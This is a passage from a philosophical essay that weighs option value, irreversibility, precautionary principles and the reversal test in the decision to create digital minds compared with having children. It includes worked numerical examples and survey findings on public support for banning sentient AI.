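Option value is the gain from keeping a choice open until we know more. Arrow and Fisher (1974) brought the idea into environmental economics in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and the economist Claude Henry published a similar analysis the same year. The legal scholar Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, describes Arrow and Fisher's example of a virgin redwood forest, which the authorities can preserve or open to logging. Nobody yet knows how valuable the forest is. If the authorities preserve it now, they can still allow logging later, but if they allow logging now, they can't get the forest back. Arrow and Fisher conclude that they should deduct the value of this lost option from the expected benefits of logging.

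Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, measures option value by comparing two ways of deciding. One is to wait, learn the facts and then pick the better course. The other is to commit at once, using averages in place of the unknown facts. The option value is the expected result of waiting minus the expected result of committing at once, and it can't be negative.

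Take the earlier example again, with lives worth +100 or −100 and a 0.6 chance of a good life for a digital mind and 0.95 for a child. Suppose that waiting would reveal which kind of life it would be. The developer would then create the digital mind only if its life would be good, for an average of +60. Creating it now yields +20, so the option is worth 40. For the child, the figures are +95 and +90, so the option is worth only 5. If waiting costs 10, the choices compare as follows:

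| | Create now | Wait, then decide | Never create |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital mind | +20 | 60 − 10 = +50 | 0 |
| Child | +90 | 95 − 10 = +85 | 0 |

A risk-neutral chooser should therefore delay the digital mind but have the child now. Waiting is worthwhile if the loss from delay is smaller than the expected loss it could prevent, which is 0.4 × 100 = 40 for the digital mind and 0.05 × 100 = 5 for the child. A couple whose child had only a 0.6 chance of a good life should also wait, if they would learn as much by waiting.

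Fisher stresses that option value does not depend on risk aversion, but risk-averse people can use it. Someone with r(p) = p² scores the digital mind at −28 if they create it now and +26 if they wait. They score the child at +80.5 now and +80.25 after waiting, so they would also have the child at once, though only narrowly. A follower of maximin would decide now never to create the digital mind, because that guarantees 0, while waiting could end at −10, the loss from waiting and then learning that the mind would suffer.

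### What delay has to achieve

The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a guide to using the idea in cost-benefit analysis, points out that waiting gains nothing if we cannot resolve our ignorance. If the developer learned nothing by waiting, waiting would yield 20 − 10 = +10, and creating the mind now would be better.

Waiting for research may be worthwhile even if its predictions are imperfect. If research could predict whether a digital life would be good with 80% accuracy, creating the mind only after a favourable result would yield 48 − 8 = 40, or 30 after subtracting 10 for the delay. That is more than the 20 from creating it without waiting, but with less than 70% accuracy, waiting would yield less than 20. An equally accurate prediction would not help the prospective parents, because even after an unfavourable result their child would have about an 83% chance of a good life, and both a risk-neutral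 couple and one with r(p) = p² would still go ahead.

In *Pausing AI is the only safe approach to digital sentience*, Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, recommends a pause whether or not we can learn more about digital experience. Option value supports a pause only if we can learn more. Elmore's other reasons would apply even if we learned nothing. For example, Elmore believes that a mind drawn from the enormous range of possible minds is likely to suffer, and also holds that it is wrong to create suffering lives but not wrong to refrain from creating happy ones.

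Delay can also help if conditions improve, as *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* notes. If better laws and kinder designs raised a digital mind's chance of a good life from 0.6 to 0.75, waiting would yield 50 − 10 = +40, even if nobody could predict how any particular life would go. Experts in Caviola and Saad's survey made a similar case for a moratorium until 2040. They said it would allow time to design happier minds and build suitable institutions, and that little would be lost because non-conscious AI could still advance. Only 8 of the 65 who answered considered such a moratorium bad, though they were asked to ignore whether anyone could enforce it.

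Prospective parents often have more to lose from waiting than developers, who can usually store a design and run it later. Sunstein observes that people would pay a great deal to keep open the option of having another child, even if they weren't sure they wanted one. Waiting can remove that option. If it brought a one-in-five chance that the couple could no longer conceive, the expected value of waiting would be 0.8 × 95 − 10 = +66, compared with +90 for having the child now.

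### Whether creation is irreversible

Nobody can undo a birth, and parents may not end a child's life because it is going badly. A developer can at least pause a program. If the developer could end a bad digital life at a total loss of 10, including whatever the mind had already suffered, creating it now would yield 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 10 = +56, compared with +50 from waiting. If software is more reversible than a birth, that favors less caution about creating digital minds.

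However, the developer has to notice that the life is bad. If the developer noticed only half of such lives and the rest ran their full course, creating the mind now would yield +38. Creating it now beats waiting only if the developer notices more than five in six. The developer also has to notice quickly. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman 2023) tentatively suggests that a mind's subjective time is proportional to the speed at which the computer runs it. If so, a mind running at 365 times human speed could suffer for a subjective year before its developer's first daily inspection.

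Ending the life may also be wrong. According to *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Human Thought* (2025), Long and colleagues recommend that companies avoid arbitrarily deleting AI systems that show properties of a conscious agent. If counting deletion as a wrong raised the total loss above 25, waiting would again be better. A developer could instead save the mind's state and stop running it. Bostrom and Shulman propose preserving the states of some early AI systems so that people can benefit them later, which would leave a suffering mind the chance of a better life. But pausing the mind would not undo its past suffering, just as curing a child does not undo what the child suffered while ill.

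Pausing also requires control of every copy. Bostrom and Shulman warn that people could copy digital minds against their will and mistreat them unseen inside a computer. Switching off the original would not help those copies. Nobody can copy a child this way, so the difference is relevant. It is a reason to guard against theft and release, but the concern is much weaker for a mind that runs on one secure machine.

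Even without theft, people might come to depend on digital minds, as they have on factory farming. Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, estimates that there could be hundreds of millions of digital minds by the early 2030s and billions by 2050. These estimates are uncertain by several orders of magnitude, and they count AI systems with traits such as stable goals, personality and general intelligence, whether or not the systems are conscious. But a society that relied on so many systems might keep using them even after learning that they suffered.

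### Whether a ban is reversible

*We should prevent the creation of artificial sentience* argues that a ban preserves option value because governments can always lift it later. This may be too optimistic, since some experts in Caviola and Saad's survey warned that a temporary moratorium could become permanent. One commenter on Elmore's post argues that enforcing a long ban would encourage a general aversion to risk, which could outlast the ban and discourage projects such as space colonisation.

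If there is a 30% chance that a ban will never end, waiting yields 0.7 × 60 − 10 = +32, which is still better than creating the digital mind now. Waiting remains better until that chance reaches 50%. People who place no value on happy digital lives would worry less about a permanent ban, but they would still lose any benefits that digital minds might bring to humans.

Caviola and Saad's participants pointed out that computing power would continue to grow during a moratorium, so when it ended, companies might create huge numbers of digital minds at once, before institutions were ready for them. Another commenter on Elmore's post suggests that a ban on only the most advanced systems could also backfire, because people might run many more copies of weaker systems to do the same work. If those systems could suffer, the ban might increase suffering.

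Sunstein makes a similar point about climate policy. Emissions can cause irreversible damage, but money spent on reducing them may also be impossible to recover. Irreversibility alone therefore can't settle whether to wait, and we have to compare the size and likelihood of the irreversible losses on each side.

Option value also doesn't support never creating digital minds, because an option is worth nothing to someone who will never use it. In the example, never creating the mind is worth 0, while waiting is worth +50. Even if the chance of a good life were only 0.2, waiting would be worth 20 − 10 = +10. *We should prevent the creation of artificial sentience* suggests that it may be best never to create such beings, but that requires a separate argument about how their lives would go or how much their happiness matters.

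Denying that happy lives count in favour of creation may not be enough to justify permanent abstention. In the earlier example where only bad lives count and each new mind brings others benefits worth 20, the digital mind scored −20 and the child +15. Waiting lowers the child's score to +9 but raises the digital mind's to 0.6 × 20 − 10 = +2, which is slightly better than never creating it. The case for permanent abstention is stronger if research can't tell us which lives would be good, or if benefits to other people can't justify creating a mind.

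### Many lives that go well or badly together

The lives of copies may all go well or badly together, which is a separate problem that already came up in Zhao's argument about long series. Suppose one project creates a thousand digital minds with independent lives, and another runs a thousand copies of a single design, which all fare alike. If each life is worth +1 or −1 and has a 0.6 chance of being good, both projects have an expected total of +200, so the expected value rule treats them the same.

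Someone who applies r(p) = p² to the totals gives the independent minds a score of about +182 and the copies −1,000 + 0.36 × 2,000 = −280. With this risk function, a gamble's score is the average of the lower result from two separate runs. Both runs of the independent project would come out close to +200, so the lower result averages about +182. Both runs of the copied project would go well only 36% of the time, and otherwise the lower result would be −1,000.

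Correlated outcomes alone wouldn't forbid human births, even if a war might harm many children at once. A thousand children, each with a 0.95 chance of a good life, would score about +892 if their outcomes were independent and +805 if they all had the same outcome. The copied digital minds score below zero because their prospects are also worse.

Real copies might not all have equally good lives. Bostrom and Shulman note that a digital mind could have a bad life because of how people treat it or because of its inherent constitution. Copies would share a constitution, but their owners might treat them differently. Suppose there is a 25% chance that the design is so flawed that every copy suffers, and that otherwise each copy independently has an 80% chance of a good life. Each copy still has a 60% chance of a good life overall, but the project now scores about −108 instead of −280.

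The score also depends on how we count copies. Bostrom and Shulman tentatively hold that running the same program twice produces twice as much conscious experience. If identical runs added nothing, a thousand identical copies would count as one mind, and the score would be −0.28. Shiller points out that one model on one cluster of chips might provide a hundred people with a virtual friend, which makes it hard to say how many minds there are.

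### Whether to be cautious about totals

The scores differ because we applied the risk function to the total. If we score each mind's prospects separately and then add the scores, as Mogensen's argument requires, each mind gets −0.28 and each project gets −280. Giving extra weight to suffering also leaves the projects equal. If a bad life counts three times as much as a good one, each project has an expected total of 600 − 1,200 = −600.

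The projects are equally risky for any single mind, which can't share in the others' fortunes. Someone who mainly wants to avoid creating any terrible life should even prefer the copies, because there is a 60% chance that none of them will have a bad life. The independent project will almost certainly produce about 400 bad lives, and its chance of producing none is less than one in 10²²¹.

Caution about totals is therefore a different concern, that everything might go wrong at once. This fear is reasonable, since a world of a thousand miserable minds contains nothing good to offset their misery. But we then have to decide which total to use. Rethink Priorities' *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?* distinguishes wanting to avoid the worst states of the world from wanting to avoid doing harm or achieving nothing with our own actions.

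A person who wants to avoid the worst states of the world has to count everyone else's welfare too. If that welfare follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10,000, adding the thousand copies raises the overall score by about 173, so a person with r(p) = p² should permit them. A company running billions of copies could still affect the total enough for this person to refuse. If the person cares only about the results of their own actions, the score remains −280 whatever happens elsewhere. But that concern is partly about the developer's own record, and prospective parents could have it too.

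Some philosophers reject this kind of caution when we choose for others. Snowden (2019), in *Should we give to more than one charity?*, argues that we should maximise expected welfare in such choices, which would make the two projects equally good. Buchak's principle, described earlier, requires more caution on other people's behalf. Even if she is right, anyone who applies that caution to the total welfare of digital minds must also apply it to the human future, where Pettigrew shows that it can favour extinction.

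Caution about totals may also favor using several designs over creating no minds. A developer could divide a project between designs, much as Buchak's cautious donors divide their money between charities. Ten designs with a hundred copies each would score about +28 if the designs succeeded or failed independently. Someone who rejects a thousand copies of one design should therefore accept this project, although each mind in it still has a 40% chance of a bad life. If they object to that chance, they are objecting to each mind's prospects, and the objection would apply equally to a child with the same prospects.

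### Learning from the first copy

Correlation also makes it easier to learn from experience. Some experts in Caviola and Saad's survey worried that a moratorium would prevent gradual, low-stakes experiments with early digital minds. Charlier's *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène* shows that irreversibility may no longer favour delay when only an irreversible commitment can produce new information, and gives the release of genetically modified organisms as an example. Digital minds may be similar if we can only find out how a design's life will go by running it.

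If all thousand copies would fare alike, the developer could run one and create the rest only if its life went well. Assuming the developer could tell whether it had, this approach would yield 0.6 × 1,000 − 0.4 × 1, or about +600, instead of +200 for creating them all at once. Someone with r(p) = p² would value it at about +359 instead of −280. Parents can learn much less from a first child about how a second child's life would go.

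But this plan deliberately exposes one mind to a 40% chance of a bad life, partly to protect or benefit later ones. The cautious person still scores creating that mind at −0.28 on its own, and would have to justify using it as a test. Most people would condemn a couple who had a first child mainly to find out whether it was safe to have more.

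## How to tell a principled exception from a motivated one

Motivated selectivity means that someone first decides that creating digital minds is wrong, then adopts a rule because it supports that conclusion. If the rule had permitted creating digital minds, they would have looked for another one. Häyry accused defenders of embryo selection of something similar.

A charge of motivated reasoning is about how someone came to hold a view, whereas a charge of inconsistency is about the view itself. Suppose a woman finds robots creepy and looks for a respectable reason to oppose digital minds. She settles on r(p) = p² and applies it to everything, including her own plans to have children. Her motive was poor, but her view is consistent and may be right. Her neighbour is sincere and has nothing against robots, but his view is arbitrary. He applies maximin to digital minds and expected value to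 babies because each seemed sensible when he thought about it.

Motives matter most when we have to take someone's word for something. Suppose a design is as likely to be safe as unsafe, and an impartial expert correctly identifies 80% of safe designs and 80% of unsafe ones. If the expert calls this design unsafe, the probability that it is unsafe rises to 80%. If the verdict comes from a campaigner who would have called any design unsafe, the probability stays at 50%. A verdict of "safe" is just as uninformative when it comes from a company that would have called any design safe. We don't need the same trust in someone who offers an argument, because we can check the steps ourselves.

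One warning sign is a rule that gives the desired verdicts only at carefully chosen settings. For example, a risk function might have the form r(p) = pˣ, with a good life worth +100 and a bad one −100. If a digital mind has a 0.6 chance of a good life and a child has 0.95, any x between about 1.36 and 13.5 forbids creating the digital mind and permits having the child. Someone with those estimates doesn't need to choose x carefully. If the child's chance were only 0.65, x would have to be between about 1.36 and 1.61, and we could fairly ask how they chose it.

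### Sunstein on the risks people ignore

People can also be selective without meaning to be. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2003) criticises the strong form of the precautionary principle, which tells us to avoid any step that creates a risk of significant harm. He argues that every available step creates such a risk, including doing nothing, so the principle forbids everything and gives no guidance. It only seems to guide us because we notice some of the risks and overlook the rest. He names several causes, all of which could affect judgements about digital minds:

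- Loss aversion makes people mind a loss more than a missed gain. A suffering digital mind looks like a loss, while a cure that nobody discovers looks like a missed gain.
- Many people wrongly believe that nature is benign. Births are natural, so their dangers may seem less serious than those of a new technology.
- The availability heuristic is the habit of judging a danger by how easily examples come to mind. Science fiction supplies plenty of examples of machines that suffer or rebel.
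- Probability neglect means concentrating on how bad an outcome would be and forgetting to ask how likely it is.
- System neglect means overlooking the wider effects of a step. One example is forgetting that a ban on advanced systems could backfire, as described earlier.

Sunstein's account explains how someone could sincerely feel that caution forbids creating digital minds but not having children, but it doesn't show that the feeling is wrong. Most of us can easily think of people whose lives have gone reasonably well. This makes births feel safe, but it is also fairly good evidence that they usually are safe.

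### Steel's requirement

In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, the philosopher Daniel Steel responds to the objection that a weak precautionary principle is empty and a strong one refutes itself. He divides such a principle into three parts: how serious the possible harm must be, how good the evidence for it must be, and what precaution to take. He requires the parts to fit together so that a principle never forbids the precaution it recommends.

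A principle might forbid anything that could conceivably lead to a catastrophe. It would then forbid building digital minds, but it would also forbid banning them, because digital minds might conceivably have stopped a plague. The principle would therefore fail Steel's requirement. One remedy is a version Steel favours, which restricts an activity only if there is a scientifically plausible mechanism by which it could lead to catastrophe. If there is such a mechanism for mass digital suffering, but none by which the ban would cause a catastrophe, this version can recommend the ban without contradicting itself.

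Whether the principle also restricts births depends on what counts as a catastrophe. If one life of agony is enough, doctors already know of mechanisms by which a birth can cause one, including several hereditary diseases. The principle would then require some couples not to conceive, and it would do so without contradiction, because their remaining childless causes no catastrophe. If only suffering on a vast scale counts, ordinary births are exempt, but so is a single digital mind on a secure machine. Steel's requirement eliminates principles that defeat themselves, but it can't stop someone from choosing the level of harm or evidence that gives the answer they want.

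### The reversal test

Some apparent caution is a preference for whatever we are used to. In *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and Ord (2006) call this preference status quo bias when it is irrational. They describe a survey of Californian electricity customers, some of whom had a much more reliable supply than others. Customers chose between six combinations of reliability and price. Among those with reliable power, 60% wanted to keep the service they had and 6% preferred the other group's cheaper, less reliable service. Among those with unreliable power, 58% wanted to keep the service they had and 6% preferred the more reliable, more expensive one.

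The reversal test applies when someone thinks increasing some quantity would be bad. We ask whether decreasing it would be good. If they think that would be bad too, they have to explain why the present amount is better than slightly more or slightly less. Bostrom and Ord's example is human intelligence. Many people who think it would be harmful to raise everyone's intelligence would also be horrified by a plan to lower it.

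This test is hard to apply to the number of digital minds. If there are none now, nobody can reduce the number, and thinking that the lowest possible number is best isn't suspicious. We can instead apply the test to the number of new minds of any kind that come into existence each year. Someone who opposes creating a thousand digital minds, and would also regret a thousand fewer births, has to explain why the present total is right. They could answer that children have better prospects. That answer doesn't depend on the status quo, because it would apply equally in a world that already had both kinds of mind.

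Bostrom and Ord consider other ways to pass the test. One is to argue that a change is too risky, but they reply that uncertainty favours leaving things alone only if the expected losses exceed the expected gains, and that even a risk-averse person must count the dangers the change would reduce. Another way is to hold that we should benefit only people who already exist or will exist whatever we do. This view applies equally to children and digital minds, as does Häyry's point that possible children have no needs.

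They also admit that the test is less decisive for large changes, because the best amount is more likely to lie within a wide range than a narrow one. Going from no digital minds to billions would be a very large change, whereas creating one would not.

A second version, the double reversal test, starts with a poison in the water supply that will slightly damage everyone's brain. A safe gene therapy can raise intelligence by just enough to compensate, so people take it. Years later the poison disappears, and everyone starts to become smarter than people were before the poisoning. Nobody would put the poison back to prevent this, which suggests that higher intelligence isn't bad.

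We can borrow the idea of changing the starting point and imagine a society of digital minds that has always reproduced by running new programs, 95% of which have good lives. Someone proposes creating the first biological child, who would have a 60% chance of a good life. A person who goes by the odds should now object to the child and accept the programs. If they still object only to the programs, something other than the odds is influencing them. If they object to whichever kind of mind is new, the novelty probably bothers them.

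### What surveys can show about motives

In a late 2024 survey of 1,099 US adults, Pauketat and colleagues found 66% support for a ban on sentient AI, up from 58% in 2021 and 62% in 2023. These percentages exclude people who had no opinion. Sentience Institute gives the 2021 wording as "I support a global ban on the development of sentience in robots/AIs." Before the 2021 results came out, the median prediction from 35 participants on the forecasting site Metaculus was only about 25% support.

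Another survey found much less support. Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, surveyed 825 US adults and 582 AI researchers in May 2024. They asked about AI with "subjective experience", which they defined as experiencing the world from a single point of view, including perceptions and feelings. Each person saw a random half of the fourteen statements, so about half the respondents saw each one.

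| Statement about AI with subjective experience | Public: agree / disagree | AI researchers: agree / disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Governments should ban it | 31% / 41% | 15% / 66% |
| Developers should never build it | 41% / 31% | 17% / 59% |
| It would be more dangerous to humanity than other AI | 59% / 14% | 46% / 25% |

Excluding people who were neutral or unsure, about 43% of the public supported a government ban. Part of the gap between that figure and the 66% Pauketat and colleagues found may come from how the researchers recruited participants. Dreksler and colleagues used Prolific, a website for research volunteers, and when Pauketat and colleagues asked 1,510 people there their own questions, support for a ban was 57%. The rest of the gap may come from the wording or from the questions people had just answered. Opinions this sensitive to the survey method are unlikely to rest on a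 settled rule about risk.

Neither survey shows why people want a ban. Dreksler and colleagues say they cannot separate concern for humans from concern for the machines or from a general sense of caution. Some findings hint that fear for humans is important. Among the public, 59% thought AI with subjective experience would be especially dangerous to humanity, while 43% thought society should protect the AI's welfare for its own sake. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) also found that people with less trust in AI companies and AI technology were more likely to support regulation.

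Experiments offer a more direct test. Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, told participants about Corion, an imaginary office assistant. Some read that Corion had feelings and moods, and others that it had none. The researchers then measured support for bans on advanced AI, including sentient AI. In an experiment with 256 people, describing Corion as sentient raised support by about 0.6 points on a seven-point scale. In another, with 741 people, it slightly lowered support. In the largest, with 1,451 people, it made no difference to support for bans, but it did make people more inclined to think that AIs deserve moral consideration.

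Support for bans did not reliably rise with moral concern, although we would expect it to if sympathy for sentient machines were the main reason for wanting a ban. But in all four experiments, people who thought AI might harm humans were more likely to support bans, with correlations between 0.45 and 0.58. This is only weak evidence about motives, because a story about one assistant, Corion, may not change anyone's mind about policy, and people who sympathise with Corion may want laws that protect it rather than prevent others like it.

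The surveys also can't show that anyone is being selective, since they included no questions about having children. In a better study, researchers would describe "a new being" with a 60% chance of a good life and ask people to choose a rule for deciding whether to create it. After people chose, the researchers would reveal whether the being was a child or a digital mind and let them change the rule. If those told it was a digital mind switched to stricter rules, and those told it was a child switched to looser ones, that would be good evidence of motivated selectivity.

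### Motives on every side

People who have or want children have an obvious reason to resist any argument that implies having them is wrong. The New Republic's *Worst-Case Scenarios* observes that people who hate thinking about worst cases may dismiss them even when that is imprudent, and that such complacency can spread through a group. Prospective parents are surrounded by people who had children and are mostly glad they did.

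People who are uneasy about machines have the opposite temptation, to accept a weak argument because it would stop something they dislike. They may also have several reasons for wanting the same policy. In *Pausing AI is the only safe approach to digital sentience*, Elmore says that PauseAI US concentrates on risks to humans in its public messaging, but that the risk of creating suffering minds is a top personal reason for supporting a pause. This isn't dishonest, but anyone who wants a pause for other reasons should ask whether the argument about suffering would convince them on its own.

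Companies that sell AI have money at stake. Dreksler and colleagues quote the head of Microsoft's AI division, who called research on AI welfare "premature, and frankly dangerous". Microsoft could more easily sell AI systems if nobody worried about how they felt. The AI researchers in the survey were much less keen on bans than the public. They may also be protecting their careers, or they may know more about the technology.

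Distrust of AI companies may bias someone against their products, but it is also relevant to Bradley and Saad's case against creating Emma, which depends on how a company would treat her.

### Three tests for an exception

Readers can put three questions to anyone who wants special caution about digital minds, including themselves:

1. Did they state the condition for caution before they reached the verdict?
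2. Do they apply it to every case that meets it, including unwelcome ones?
3. Would they stop being cautious if the condition no longer held?

The order in the first question is only a clue, because people often react first and work out the reason later, and that reason may still be sound. A condition deserves more suspicion if someone adds it after hearing an awkward comparison and its only effect is to exclude the awkward case. For example, a person might start with "never risk creating a terrible life", hear that human births also carry that risk, and change the rule to "never risk creating a terrible life in a computer".

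Elmore's condition does better. Elmore is cautious about language models because, unlike many animals, they have no brain with the same evolutionary origin as ours. A child has a human brain, so the condition distinguishes children from language models without mentioning machines. It also gives an answer to the third question. When a commenter brought up digital copies of human brains, Elmore replied that these would be much less worrying than unfamiliar designs, although small copying errors might still cause hidden suffering. Someone who was equally cautious about every design, however brain-like, could not be relying on this condition.

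The second question is often the most revealing, and it also applies to people who favor creating digital minds. A developer who thinks a 0.6 chance of a good life is high enough to justify creating a digital mind should be willing to say the same to a couple whose child would have that chance.

Now suppose someone says we shouldn't create a digital mind with a 0.6 chance of a good life because nobody should create any mind with a chance below 0.7. This rule allows a couple to conceive an ordinary child with a 0.95 chance. But if their child would inherit a painful, incurable illness and have only a 0.3 chance of a good life, the rule forbids conceiving the child, and by a wider margin than it forbids creating the digital mind.

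The person might reply that 0.3 is too low because people with severe illnesses often value their lives. That may well be true, and if the real figure is 0.75, the couple may go ahead. But the person then can't assume that a digital life would be bad just because it would be hard. They might say instead that the parents' love can make up for the poor odds, but then the same should apply to a digital mind with devoted guardians. Or they might say that the state shouldn't interfere in a couple's decision, which is a reason not to pass a law but doesn't settle whether the couple should have the child. If they accept the figure of 0.3, offer no other relevant difference and still approve of the birth, then the 0.7 threshold was not their real reason for rejecting the digital mind.
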